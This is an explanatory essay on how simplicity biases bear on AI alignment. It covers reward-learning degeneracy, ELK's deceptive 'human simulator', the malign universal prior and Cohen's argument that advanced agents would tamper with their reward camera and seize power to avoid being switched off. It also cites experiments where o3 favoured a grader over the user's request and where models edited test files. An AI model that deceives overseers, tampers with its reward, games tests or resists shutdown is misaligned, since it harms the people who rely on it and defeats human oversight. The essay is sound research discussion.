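| Greedy | Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

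An assistant that adopted the intended pair would bring her salad. With the negated pair or the greedy pair, it would bring cake. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to bring her anything. With the anti-greedy pair, it would bring salad, but only by luck, because that pair implies that whatever she does is the worst thing for her, so the assistant would also try to stop her from drinking water.

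Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate and show how to build them for any policy π. The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with −R_π. The indifferent planner returns π for any reward function and is paired with one that gives zero to everything.

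### Why the wrong pairs are short

Anyone with a program for some fitting pair can obtain the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that goes through the available actions and keeps the best so far, and R_π only checks whether an action is the one that π would take. So for every fitting pair (p, R),

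K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the number of bits in the extra instructions. Since this also holds for the shortest fitting pair, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. The result applies to languages in which c is small, which Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable. They concede that a contrived language could make the intended pair the shortest.

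Similarly, if we reverse the signs in both the planner and the reward function, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. So for every plausible account of what the woman wants, another of almost the same length says she wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative is too strong if the learner is sensitive to single bits. Suppose the negated planner-reward pair is 10 bits longer than the original. The universal prior then gives the original about 1,000 times as much weight, and a learner that always picked the shortest pair would never pick the negated one. Their theorem also shows that the degenerate pairs can't be much longer than the intended pair, but not that they are shorter. To show that a learner following the razor would prefer a degenerate pair, they would also need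 to show that the intended pair is more than c bits longer than the shortest pair.

### Why the intended pair is probably long

They call this step a conjecture and offer qualitative arguments for it. The intended pair has to contain a lot of information about people's mistakes. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the intended planner must include the exact size of each effect. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the greedy pair treats no action as a mistake and the anti-greedy pair treats every action as one.

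Behaviour also doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one pair as the intended one therefore adds information about whoever is judging, which the policy alone doesn't contain.

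Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because people can easily overlook a short program.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. A penalty on running time has little effect on the indifferent pair, which never uses its reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy itself. If we penalise only the complexity of the reward function, the zero reward scores best, and if we penalise only the planner's, the greedy planner scores well. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of all situations with the greedy pair in the other half could still meet that requirement.

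People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a system given a few of these could learn the rest from data. For the woman with the cake, one such assumption might be that what she says she wants when no food is in sight counts for more than what she reaches for.

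### Could the intended pair be the shortest after all?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that these arguments show only that the intended pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, since it comes from an enormous network of brain cells. Perhaps the shortest program that generates the woman's behaviour applies the intended planner to the intended reward function. Each degenerate pair contains a copy of her policy, so its shortest program would have to contain the intended pair plus a few extra instructions. A learner that searched pairs from shortest to longest would then find the intended pair first. Kokotajlo doesn't believe this is the case, but he argues that nothing in the paper rules it out.

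He adds that a similar argument would undermine the razor in physics, where scientists explain events by laws and starting conditions. Someone could propose a degenerate pair in which the starting condition is a complete record of everything that happens and the only law is to read it out. Few people would take this as proof that the razor can't help us find the laws of nature.

Armstrong replies with an analogy about compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and another unpacks into the same picture and a very detailed second picture. The second file must be larger, unless there is a simple way to derive the detailed picture from the shared one. The shared picture stands for the woman's behaviour, and the detailed one for the facts about which of her choices are mistakes and by how much. Nobody has found a simple way to derive those facts from behaviour, which he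 takes as evidence that there isn't one. He thinks physicists mainly want to predict events, and unlimited data and computing power would be enough for that. A learner that could predict the woman perfectly would still have to separate her wants from her mistakes.

Kokotajlo answers that the analogy assumes what is in dispute. If the shortest program for her behaviour already uses the intended pair, the facts about her mistakes add no complexity. Armstrong accepts that this is possible but thinks the claim needs support.

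Kokotajlo is right about the logic, and the paper's main conclusion is less certain than its theorem. But his hypothesis requires the brain to divide into a planner and a reward function where we would draw the line. He expects that the shortest account of a person will have many parts, and that people will have to debate which of them an AI system should be faithful to. The cake example shows why this is hard. Her brain might really add 0.6 to anything sweet. We could call that a bias in the planner, which leaves cake worth 0.3 to her, or we could call it enjoyment, which makes cake worth 0.9 and means she planned perfectly. The computation is the same either way, and the second description is, if anything, shorter.

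Looking inside a person's head may still sometimes help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has strong cards at poker and decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want the money and call because her cards make her think she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could see her decision procedure could tell which she wants, but only if they already knew what its variables stood for.

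### A reporter that repeats what people believe

A learner can also miss what its designers meant when the question has a plain factual answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor works out what a camera will show if the system takes various actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The engineers train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence.

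At least two reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera with a picture of the diamond on it, and does it so well that nobody could tell. The direct translator would report that the diamond has gone, and the human simulator would report that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make no mistakes, both reporters fit the data perfectly. (If they do make mistakes, the human simulator fits better, because it makes the same ones.)

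Christiano and colleagues consider whether engineers could get the direct translator by penalising complexity. The penalty may favour the direct translator less as the predictor becomes more advanced. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, but that model stays the same size however advanced the predictor becomes. The direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, but this dictionary may grow. If the predictor represents the room in terms of atoms or fields, it may take a long program to specify which arrangements of them count as a diamond.

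Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10 million bits, a dictionary for a modest predictor takes 2 million, and one for a much stranger predictor takes 50 million. A learner that always chose the shortest reporter would be honest with the modest predictor and deceptive with the strange one, so the penalty would fail when people most needed to rely on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues admit that their physics example isn't realistic, and they don't claim that this failure is likely. They look for training methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can conceive of one way it would fail.

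*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats penalising computation as a more promising approach. The human simulator has to carry out inference in the human model each time it answers a question, whereas the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This advantage could last as predictors grow, but only if the training questions require enough difficult reasoning. If the questions are easy, the human simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while the direct translator needs more because it has to search an ever larger model.

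Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator doesn't need most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think consistent with the video. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this version of it is too.

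### Programs with agents inside them

Paul Christiano, one of the three who imagined the diamond, had argued in 2016 that a very strong preference for short programs could itself be dangerous. His argument concerns the universal prior, which favours short programs however long they run. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings with goals evolve in some of these universes.
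2. The beings could work out that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions, and that programs like the one simulating them contribute to its predictions.
3. They could take control of some part of their universe that a short program would read as its output, and use it to reproduce the data that the other party has seen.
4. Since the program has predicted well, it has weight. At a crucial moment, the beings could output a false prediction that leads the other party to serve their goals.

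To show that such programs could be short, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life would grow, and an instruction for reading the output might take 16 bytes in all, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so the simulated universe would be a very small part of any program that fits the data.

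But a program's weight depends on how long it is compared with its rivals. Sixteen bytes is 128 bits, which the universal prior penalises by a factor of about 10³⁸ unless the beings save bits elsewhere. Xu thinks they can, because they needn't predict everything. They might attend only to the one universe in a million or a billion whose version of the prior favours them, and to the one decision in a thousand that matters. Together these restrictions would save 30 to 40 bits, so the argument works only if the beings save more in other ways. For example, they can also ignore the vast number of places in a universe where nobody is making predictions, but there is no good estimate of how many bits that would save.

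Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a program without the beings can make the same savings. It could directly use whatever method the beings use to pick out important worlds that they could exploit, without having to describe a universe whose inhabitants decide to do this. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own world. A defender can answer that "important" may be a long concept to write down from scratch, while a simple universe can produce beings who work it out for themselves. Which program is shorter then depends on the language and on lengths that nobody has measured.

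A more obvious reply is that a program that predicts correctly for a long time and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. Xu answers that the program contains no instruction to switch. The beings decide to switch, as a schemer would, which adds nothing to the program's length.

Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes a different doubt. If the universal prior is a sound way to form beliefs, and it gives real weight to the possibility that we are in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should take that possibility seriously too. On this view, the owners' influence isn't an attack. Wyeth has since moved somewhat towards Christiano's position.

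No one can run the universal prior, so the argument matters in practice only if it extends to learners with limited computation. The essay *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) objects that the beings would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computing power than it does. One reply there is that such gaps in computing power are common, because nearly every problem has both slow and fast solutions. Xu thinks a penalty on running time might reduce the beings' influence, since they must evolve, learn their own physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. But if the penalty is only the logarithm of the running time, a simulation of 2²⁰⁰ steps adds no more than 200 bits to the penalty.

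A reviewer of Xu's post argues that the problem isn't limited to the universal prior. The reviewer says the argument requires a learner that favours simple explanations, has hypotheses directly about its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what beings in other universes would do. The reviewer thinks any powerful agent must favour simple explanations. But the networks in the experiments described earlier favoured functions that compress well, measured on 128 inputs. That is far from a preference for the shortest program regardless of how long it runs, which gives simulated universes their weight.

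### Where the razor is a premise

Someone who rejects the predictive razor can therefore dismiss Christiano's argument about simulated beings, at least in this form. If a learner doesn't particularly favor short programs, the short description of the beings' universe gives their program no advantage.

The other two problems remain even if we reject the razor. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the learner a simplicity bias to see whether it would be enough, and without one the learner could still choose any reward function. They do need the razor to predict that the learner would settle on a degenerate pair. Christiano and colleagues treat a complexity penalty as something engineers might add, and the human simulator fits the training data with or without it. So evidence that trained networks have only a weak bias toward short programs would make simulated beings less of a worry, but it wouldn't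 make a network any more likely to learn what the woman wants or to report that the diamond has gone.

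## The reward argument, which assumes only that no large bias exists

Michael Cohen, who joined Marcus Hutter in disputing the argument about simulated beings, also argues that a very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would probably try to seize control of its own reward. He uses simplicity to defend only one step of this argument, and that step assumes much less than the predictive razor does. It requires only that the agent isn't overwhelmingly biased against the dangerous hypothesis. Cohen made the argument in a paper with Hutter and Michael Osborne, and he explains it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

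### The box and the camera

Cohen first sets aside the worry that designers might reward the wrong thing. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Engineers want an agent to raise this number. Nobody has a convincing way to write a program that chooses actions to make the world better, so they use the number as a reward. They point a camera at the box, software reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result. Engineers can give a chess agent the rules that determine what its moves do, but nobody has such rules for the real world, so this agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

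At least two hypotheses explain the rewards the agent has received so far. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, which is far from the agent's computation, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records, which is closer. Other hypotheses put the source of the reward closer still, such as in the signal on a wire after the software has read the digits.

The table shows what the two models predict, with invented numbers.

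| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper marked "1" covers the box | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

A thousand ordinary days would leave the odds between the models unchanged, just as more mangoes of medium softness did. The sheet of paper would test them, because the computer processes whatever the camera sees. The agent would receive a reward of 1, which would show that the distal model is false.

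This problem is worse for the designers than the warehouse robot's. Engineers could give the robot evidence for the intended goal by moving the dock during training, but when something comes between the box and the camera, the evidence favours the model the designers didn't intend.

### Six assumptions

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent and its situation:

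1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it tests a hypothesis when the information is worth more than the test costs.
3. Before any test, it doesn't consider the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal model.
4. Testing the two models against each other costs it relatively little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power over the world to control its reward.
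6. It can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs a test like the one with the piece of paper and adopts the proximal model. Under that model, the best plan is to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible. People would switch the agent off if they caught it tampering, so a lasting plan has to prevent that. Cohen thinks that such an agent would keep spending resources to raise its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent, for example by defending itself against comets. People need some of those resources to grow food. The last assumption implies that they would probably fail to stop the agent.

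Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, violates the assumption that a test loses the agent little reward, because a test takes up much of the time it cares about. Cohen encourages other researchers to look for safe designs that violate the assumptions in other ways.

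### How large is a large bias?

The third assumption holds if the agent favours the proximal model, finds the two models equally plausible, or moderately favours the distal model. It fails only if the agent is so strongly biased towards the distal model that it has no reason to test that model.

Cohen gives no general figure for how strong that is. A simplified calculation, which is not his, gives an idea of the scale. Let p be the probability that the agent gives the proximal model, V the reward it would gain from knowing that this model is true, and c the reward that a test would cost. Testing then pays if

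p × V > c.

If V is a million times c, testing pays unless p is below one in a million. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the agent's bias towards the distal model must exceed about 20 bits to prevent the test. Each doubling of V/c adds one bit to this threshold:

| V/c | Bias needed to prevent the test |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| 1 million | about 20 bits |
| 1 billion | about 30 bits |
| 1 trillion | about 40 bits |

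In Cohen's example of a test not worth running, an agent considers one hypothesis a billion times as likely as another and cares only about its next five rewards. If each reward is at most 1, the agent can gain at most 5, so the test is worth running only if it means giving up less than about five billionths of a reward. An agent with the same bias but a longer horizon could still run the test. Suppose it receives a reward every second, cares equally about the next million years, and would gain 0.1 per second by controlling the camera, for a total of about 3 trillion. If running the test means giving up one reward, only a bias of more than about 41 bits would prevent it.

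These figures depend on the test being safe for the agent. Suppose the agent currently earns 0.9 per second, and the test carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will notice and switch it off for good. The expected loss is 0.0009 per second of its future, and the possible gain is 0.1 per second. The ratio of gain to loss is about 111 however long the future is, so a bias of about 7 bits would be enough to stop the agent from running the test. The risk of being switched off, which gives the agent a reason to seek power, therefore also gives it a reason not to experiment. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that sacrifice little reward, but they would have to be inconspicuous as well as quick.

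V also depends on what the agent could do with the knowledge. If it thinks it has only one chance in a thousand of gaining lasting control over the camera, that lowers V by a factor of a thousand and the threshold by about 10 bits. So whether a bias counts as "large" depends partly on what we assume about which actions are available and who would win a contest for control.

The agent might learn the answer without running a test. Suppose a smudge on the lens turns an 8 into a 3, and the agent finds out from another source what the box displayed. If each model allows a 1 percent chance that the reward won't match its prediction, the misreading shifts the odds towards the proximal model by a factor of at least 99. Three such accidents would shift them by a factor of about 970,000, which almost cancels a 20-bit bias.

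### Chess players and agents that know about cameras

Cohen uses simplicity to judge whether the third assumption holds for a particular agent. He thinks it fails for a chess program because the hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than the hypothesis that the program is on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and issues a reward when it evaluates the game as a win. A rational chess program would therefore spend no time on the more complicated hypothesis. The program would also struggle to test that hypothesis, since it can only move pieces.

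By contrast, an agent that does many kinds of work in the world has to model cameras, computers and other infrastructure anyway. Cohen says that the hypothesis that its reward depends on what the camera sees therefore doesn't add much complexity to its model. This is the point about conditional complexity, that a hypothesis adds little complexity for a learner that already has its parts.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a description of the physical world takes a million bits. For the chess program, the proximal model is about a million bits longer than the distal one. For the general agent, both models need the description, and they differ only in whether they treat the number on the box or the number in the camera as the reward. Either model might be shorter by a few bits.

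A reader who rejects the razor can reach similar judgments in other ways. A chess program that has seen only chess positions has no information from which to form a hypothesis about cameras. People who hear about the box easily think of both models, and the first assumption says that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses. But an agent can think of a hypothesis and still give it a probability of less than one in a million, so someone who takes this route also needs a reason to think that the agent will take the proximal model seriously. (There are also other ways to estimate the bias.)

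The third assumption concerns a single comparison, and readers can support or reject it by whatever method they trust. Rejecting Occam's razor removes only Cohen's reason for thinking that the bias is huge for chess programs and modest for general agents, because the other steps of the argument don't depend on the razor.

A strong simplicity bias could even count against Cohen's conclusion. Suppose V/c is a million. If an agent's preference for a model halves with each extra bit of length, the distal model needs to be only about 20 bits shorter to prevent the test, and changing the language the programs are written in could produce a difference that small. If the preference halves only with every ten extra bits, the distal model has to be about 200 bits shorter. Evidence that learners have only a weak simplicity bias therefore makes the third assumption somewhat easier to accept, but it weakens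 the simplicity argument for scheming.

The third assumption may be less likely to hold in inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent infers people's goals from their actions. Cohen says that such an agent faces a similar ambiguity about whether people acted to bring about good results or to make the agent's computer record humanlike actions. He finds it a bit more plausible here that the agent would dismiss the proximal model from the start. That seems right, since few human actions make sense as attempts to produce a recording.

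### Making the proximal model more complex

One of the podcast's hosts suggests holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that these readings aren't real rewards. Suppose the box shows 0.4, the paper has 0.9 written on it, and an engineer presses a button that means "the reward is not 0.9". The distal model is already consistent with this. The proximal model fits only with an added exception, such as "the reward is what the camera sees, or zero if someone is pressing the button".

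Cohen sees this mainly as a way to make the proximal model more complex. With enough such changes, engineers might bias the agent so strongly against the proximal model that the agent never takes it seriously. He offers this as an idea for others to investigate.

The idea faces at least two difficulties. First, a single exception covers every press of the button, so pressing it a thousand times adds no more length to the proximal model than pressing it once. To add 20 bits or more, engineers would have to keep inventing exceptions that share no short description. Second, an agent that understood what the engineers were doing could summarise all of these exceptions as "the reward is what the camera sees, except during the engineers' exercises".

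The other difficulty is that the method works only if the agent favours simpler hypotheses, by a measure of complexity that the engineers can estimate. It therefore relies on the predictive razor much more heavily than Cohen's argument does.

They could instead make the equipment harder to tamper with. Cohen replies that he already assumes tampering is hard, since the agent would have to take over the world to get away with it for long.

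### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Many researchers dispute that agents trained by reinforcement learning want reward at all. The best-known objection is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for instance, would have to prefer the reward to the pizza. Turner argues that using reward to adjust an agent during training doesn't by itself make it a reward optimizer. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which strengthen whatever behaviour led to reward and don't build a separate model of the world.

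Cohen's interviewer illustrates the objection with dogs. Suppose a breeder gives no treats, but picks the dog that best performs a trick from a litter of ten, breeds from it, and repeats this for many generations. The resulting dogs would do the trick well, but none of them would ever have received a treat or learned to want one.

Cohen's reply avoids the word "reward". He describes an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another and has to work out during each game what counts as success. It must learn what to aim for from some observation, such as the score, so it treats that observation as evidence about its goal. Since the observation reaches the agent through a physical process, the agent may be able to interfere with that process. He gives the example of a chatbot that learns what its user wants from remarks like "perfect, that's great". The chatbot might consider the hypothesis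 that all that matters is what the microphone picks up.

Cohen also doubts that an agent that isn't trying to earn reward could earn far more of it than any person could. In his view, saying that a chess program wants to win and has no interest in reward amounts to saying that it has an enormous inductive bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. He prefers the second wording because it prompts designers to ask whether their system really has such a bias.

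The two sides would expect different reactions to the sheet of paper. An agent that treats the incoming number as evidence about its goal would conclude that its goal had been the camera's reading, while an agent that had come to care about the box would conclude that it had only fooled the camera. No test result could change the second agent's goal, so it would have no reason to run the test, however small its initial bias, and the 20-bit threshold wouldn't apply to it.

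Cohen's video games show that a versatile agent must learn what to do from signals, but not that it must pursue those signals. A new employee learns what the job requires from a manager's comments, and seldom concludes that the job is to hear certain comments. Cohen could answer that people start with a strong bias against that conclusion, and that nobody has shown that trained agents would share it. His argument is therefore most convincing for agents built to maximise a signal they keep receiving. For a network trained by policy gradients, someone would also have to show that training produces the kind of hypothesis testing he describes. Cohen expects this in sufficiently advanced networks, because policies that test hypotheses would earn more reward.

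The agents in CoinRun ran past the coin without testing whether it mattered. Discussing a similar example, Cohen says that an advanced agent should try the most plausible goal first and change its behaviour as soon as it sees how much reward this brings. He recognises that agents in such experiments may no longer receive any reward signal to learn from. He also expects agents that become certain of one of several indistinguishable hypotheses to be less capable as a result. He may be right, but then the argument applies only to agents more flexible than the ones in those experiments.

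Evolution seems to support the objection. It selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people don't care about that directly. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can act only on lives that people have lived. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough for evolution to adapt human motives to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such an opportunity and adjust an agent before it arose. He concedes that with poor selection or long gaps between updates, training might fail to produce anything that maximises reward.

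Language models provide some more direct evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a short account of experiments on o3, describes a case in which the model was asked for a random odd number. A seemingly stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. It gave the information about the grader more weight than the user's request, much as we would expect from Cohen's argument.

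But the model didn't try to interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their results don't show that the model was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. They cite a finding by Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. If a model already represents the process that rewards it, it can easily form hypotheses about that process. This supports the third assumption, although a model can be aware of a grader without wanting its approval.

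### A safety proof that builds in simplicity

Cohen had earlier used simplicity for the opposite purpose, to prove that a certain agent would eventually be safe. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent writes text on a screen, and the operator replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode. By the time its actions could affect the outside world, the agent has already received all the rewards it was trying to maximise.

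The computer stores those rewards in its memory, which still leaves a loophole. The agent might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting some process outside that would later change the stored values. In one model of the world, its reward is what the operator gives, and in another it is what the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the data, which is the same ambiguity as with the box and the camera.

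Cohen and colleagues deal with it by choosing the agent's prior. Each model of the world is a program that can use only a limited amount of memory, ℓ cells, to work out what happens during an episode. Between episodes it can use as much memory as it likes. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 1/1,000, a model that needs ten more cells than another gets 10⁻³⁰ times as much weight, other things being equal. A later version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, specifies the rest of the prior, which also gives more weight to programs with simpler algorithms.

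They call a model "benign" if the rewards in an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. A benign model can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and simulate it afterwards, when memory is unlimited. A model in which those events can alter the current reward must track them during the episode. This is the intuition behind their space requirements assumption, that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during episodes than the true model of the world does.

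The proof combines this assumption with two results. The agent plans with whichever model it currently finds most probable, and that model eventually becomes accurate. If β is small enough, then from some point on the chosen model will probably also need no more memory than the true one. Under the space requirements assumption, an accurate model that needs this little memory must be benign. The probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 0. An agent that plans with a benign model expects no benefit from power outside the room.

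This proof depends on simplicity far more than the reward argument does. The reward argument still holds when the bias against the dangerous model is a million to one, and sometimes when it is much larger. The safety proof holds only if every accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true model. Designers can make even a one-cell difference decisive by choosing a small enough β, but if a dangerous model needs less memory, a smaller β makes the agent favour it more.

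The designers also specify the agent's prior, so the theorem doesn't depend on whether ordinary learners favour simple hypotheses. One can still doubt that we can learn much from it about a trained network, whose biases nobody specified. Cohen and colleagues call their agent "wildly intractable", because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. They have only informal arguments about its behaviour before it settles on benign models. For example, they expect it to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

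In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the space requirements assumption by testing a looser claim, that larger environments take more memory to model. They used ten simulated control tasks from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public record of how well different agents perform. For each task, they picked the agent that seemed to use the least memory among those that used neural networks and scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of values describing the task's state as a stand-in for the environment's size.

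Tasks with more state values generally needed networks with wider layers. Driving a car up a hill, with two state values, needed a width of 20, while a two-legged walker with 24 needed 400. But a pendulum task with three values needed a width of only 8, and a harder version of the walker, also with 24 values, needed 1,600, so difficulty seems to matter too. A network can also perform a task well without modelling its environment, so the width of its layers is an indirect measure of what the assumption is about.

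Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter. They say they mainly wanted to show that researchers can test the assumption. They suggest next comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing the room alone with the room plus the outside world. They found no existing data for that comparison.

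## Other ways to predict biases, and arguments that do not need the razor

Judging Cohen's third assumption requires estimating how strongly an agent would favour the box over the camera as the source of its reward. Cohen estimates this by comparing the complexity of the two models. Someone who doubts that learners favour simple hypotheses can instead look at how similar agents behave in tests, which characters they learned to imitate from human writing, the order in which they learned things, or which motives their training strengthens.

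### Planting an ambiguity

Researchers can test a learner's bias directly by training it on data that two hypotheses fit equally well, then giving it a case where the hypotheses make different predictions. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin. Engineers could run the same kind of test on the box and the camera in a simulated office. In training, the agent would earn whatever number a simulated camera read off a display, and nothing would come between the camera and the display. The engineers would then leave a sheet of paper marked "1" on the desk and see whether the agent put it in front of the camera.

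An agent that covers the display and keeps it covered has adopted something like the proximal model. An agent that leaves the paper alone is harder to interpret, because it may be pursuing the number on the display, but it may also never test hypotheses or not have worked out what the paper could do.

The experiment could also measure the strength of the bias. In the simplified calculation given earlier, a rational agent runs a test only if it considers the proximal model probable enough to justify giving up some reward, and the engineers can set how much. An agent that gives up one reward for a chance to gain a thousand must assign the proximal model a probability of more than 1 in 1,000, so its bias against that model is less than about 10 bits.

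Counting agents is a much less efficient way to show that a bias is large. Suppose the engineers train 100 agents from different random starts and none of them goes for the camera. With 95 percent confidence, they can conclude only that fewer than about 3 percent of such agents would do so, which corresponds to a bias of about 5 bits. To bring that limit down to one in a million, they would need about three million agents without a single exception. (The share of agents that pursue the camera also isn't the same as the probability that any one agent gives the proximal model.)

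A small agent in a simulated office may not be a good guide to a very advanced one, which might also recognise that it is being tested. Engineers would learn from the results, but the agent would get no evidence for the distal model. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, find that an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate a message from what the message refers to. If it concludes that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, no observation can refute that. Engineers who caught such an agent pursuing the camera would have to change how it learns or plans, because sending more rewards couldn't correct it.

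### Which character would do this?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the characters a language model can play to predict how it will generalise. In pretraining, a model learns to predict human writing, and to do that well it has to simulate the real people and fictional characters who appear there. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the user reads. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona.

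Marks and colleagues predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that response to that input, because they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38. A rule about birds would have fitted the training data, and "write as if it were the nineteenth century" isn't obviously a shorter rule. But a person who uses those names probably lived when there were 38 states.

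The reasoning resembles Bayesian updating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after pretraining a careful programmer is 1,000 times as probable as a saboteur, and that a saboteur is 50 times as likely to put an unrequested security flaw into a program. Two such flaws multiply the odds of the saboteur by 2,500, making it 2.5 times as probable as the careful programmer. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have supplied it and the odds wouldn't have changed.

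Experiments fit this prediction. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave broadly, but when researchers changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broad misbehavior didn't appear. A defender of the razor can explain this too, since "do what the user asks" is a short rule that fits the altered data. The bird names are harder to explain by the length of the rule alone.

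Researchers have also looked for these characters inside models. Wang and co-authors found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that the traits of human characters can transfer to the Assistant when a model trains only on third-person stories about them. This supports the idea that the model's representations of the Assistant and other characters overlap, but it is harder to explain as Bayesian updating, because the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence.

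They don't discuss the box and the camera, but their method suggests an answer. Most people in human writing care about what a measurement is for, which favours the distal model. A patient with a fever, for example, usually wants to get well, not just to cool the thermometer. But human writing also includes students who alter their grades and fictional machines that seize power. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Training can also point to a worse character. If a model earns reward by editing the files that test its code, the Assistant starts to look like a cheat, who might well cover the box.

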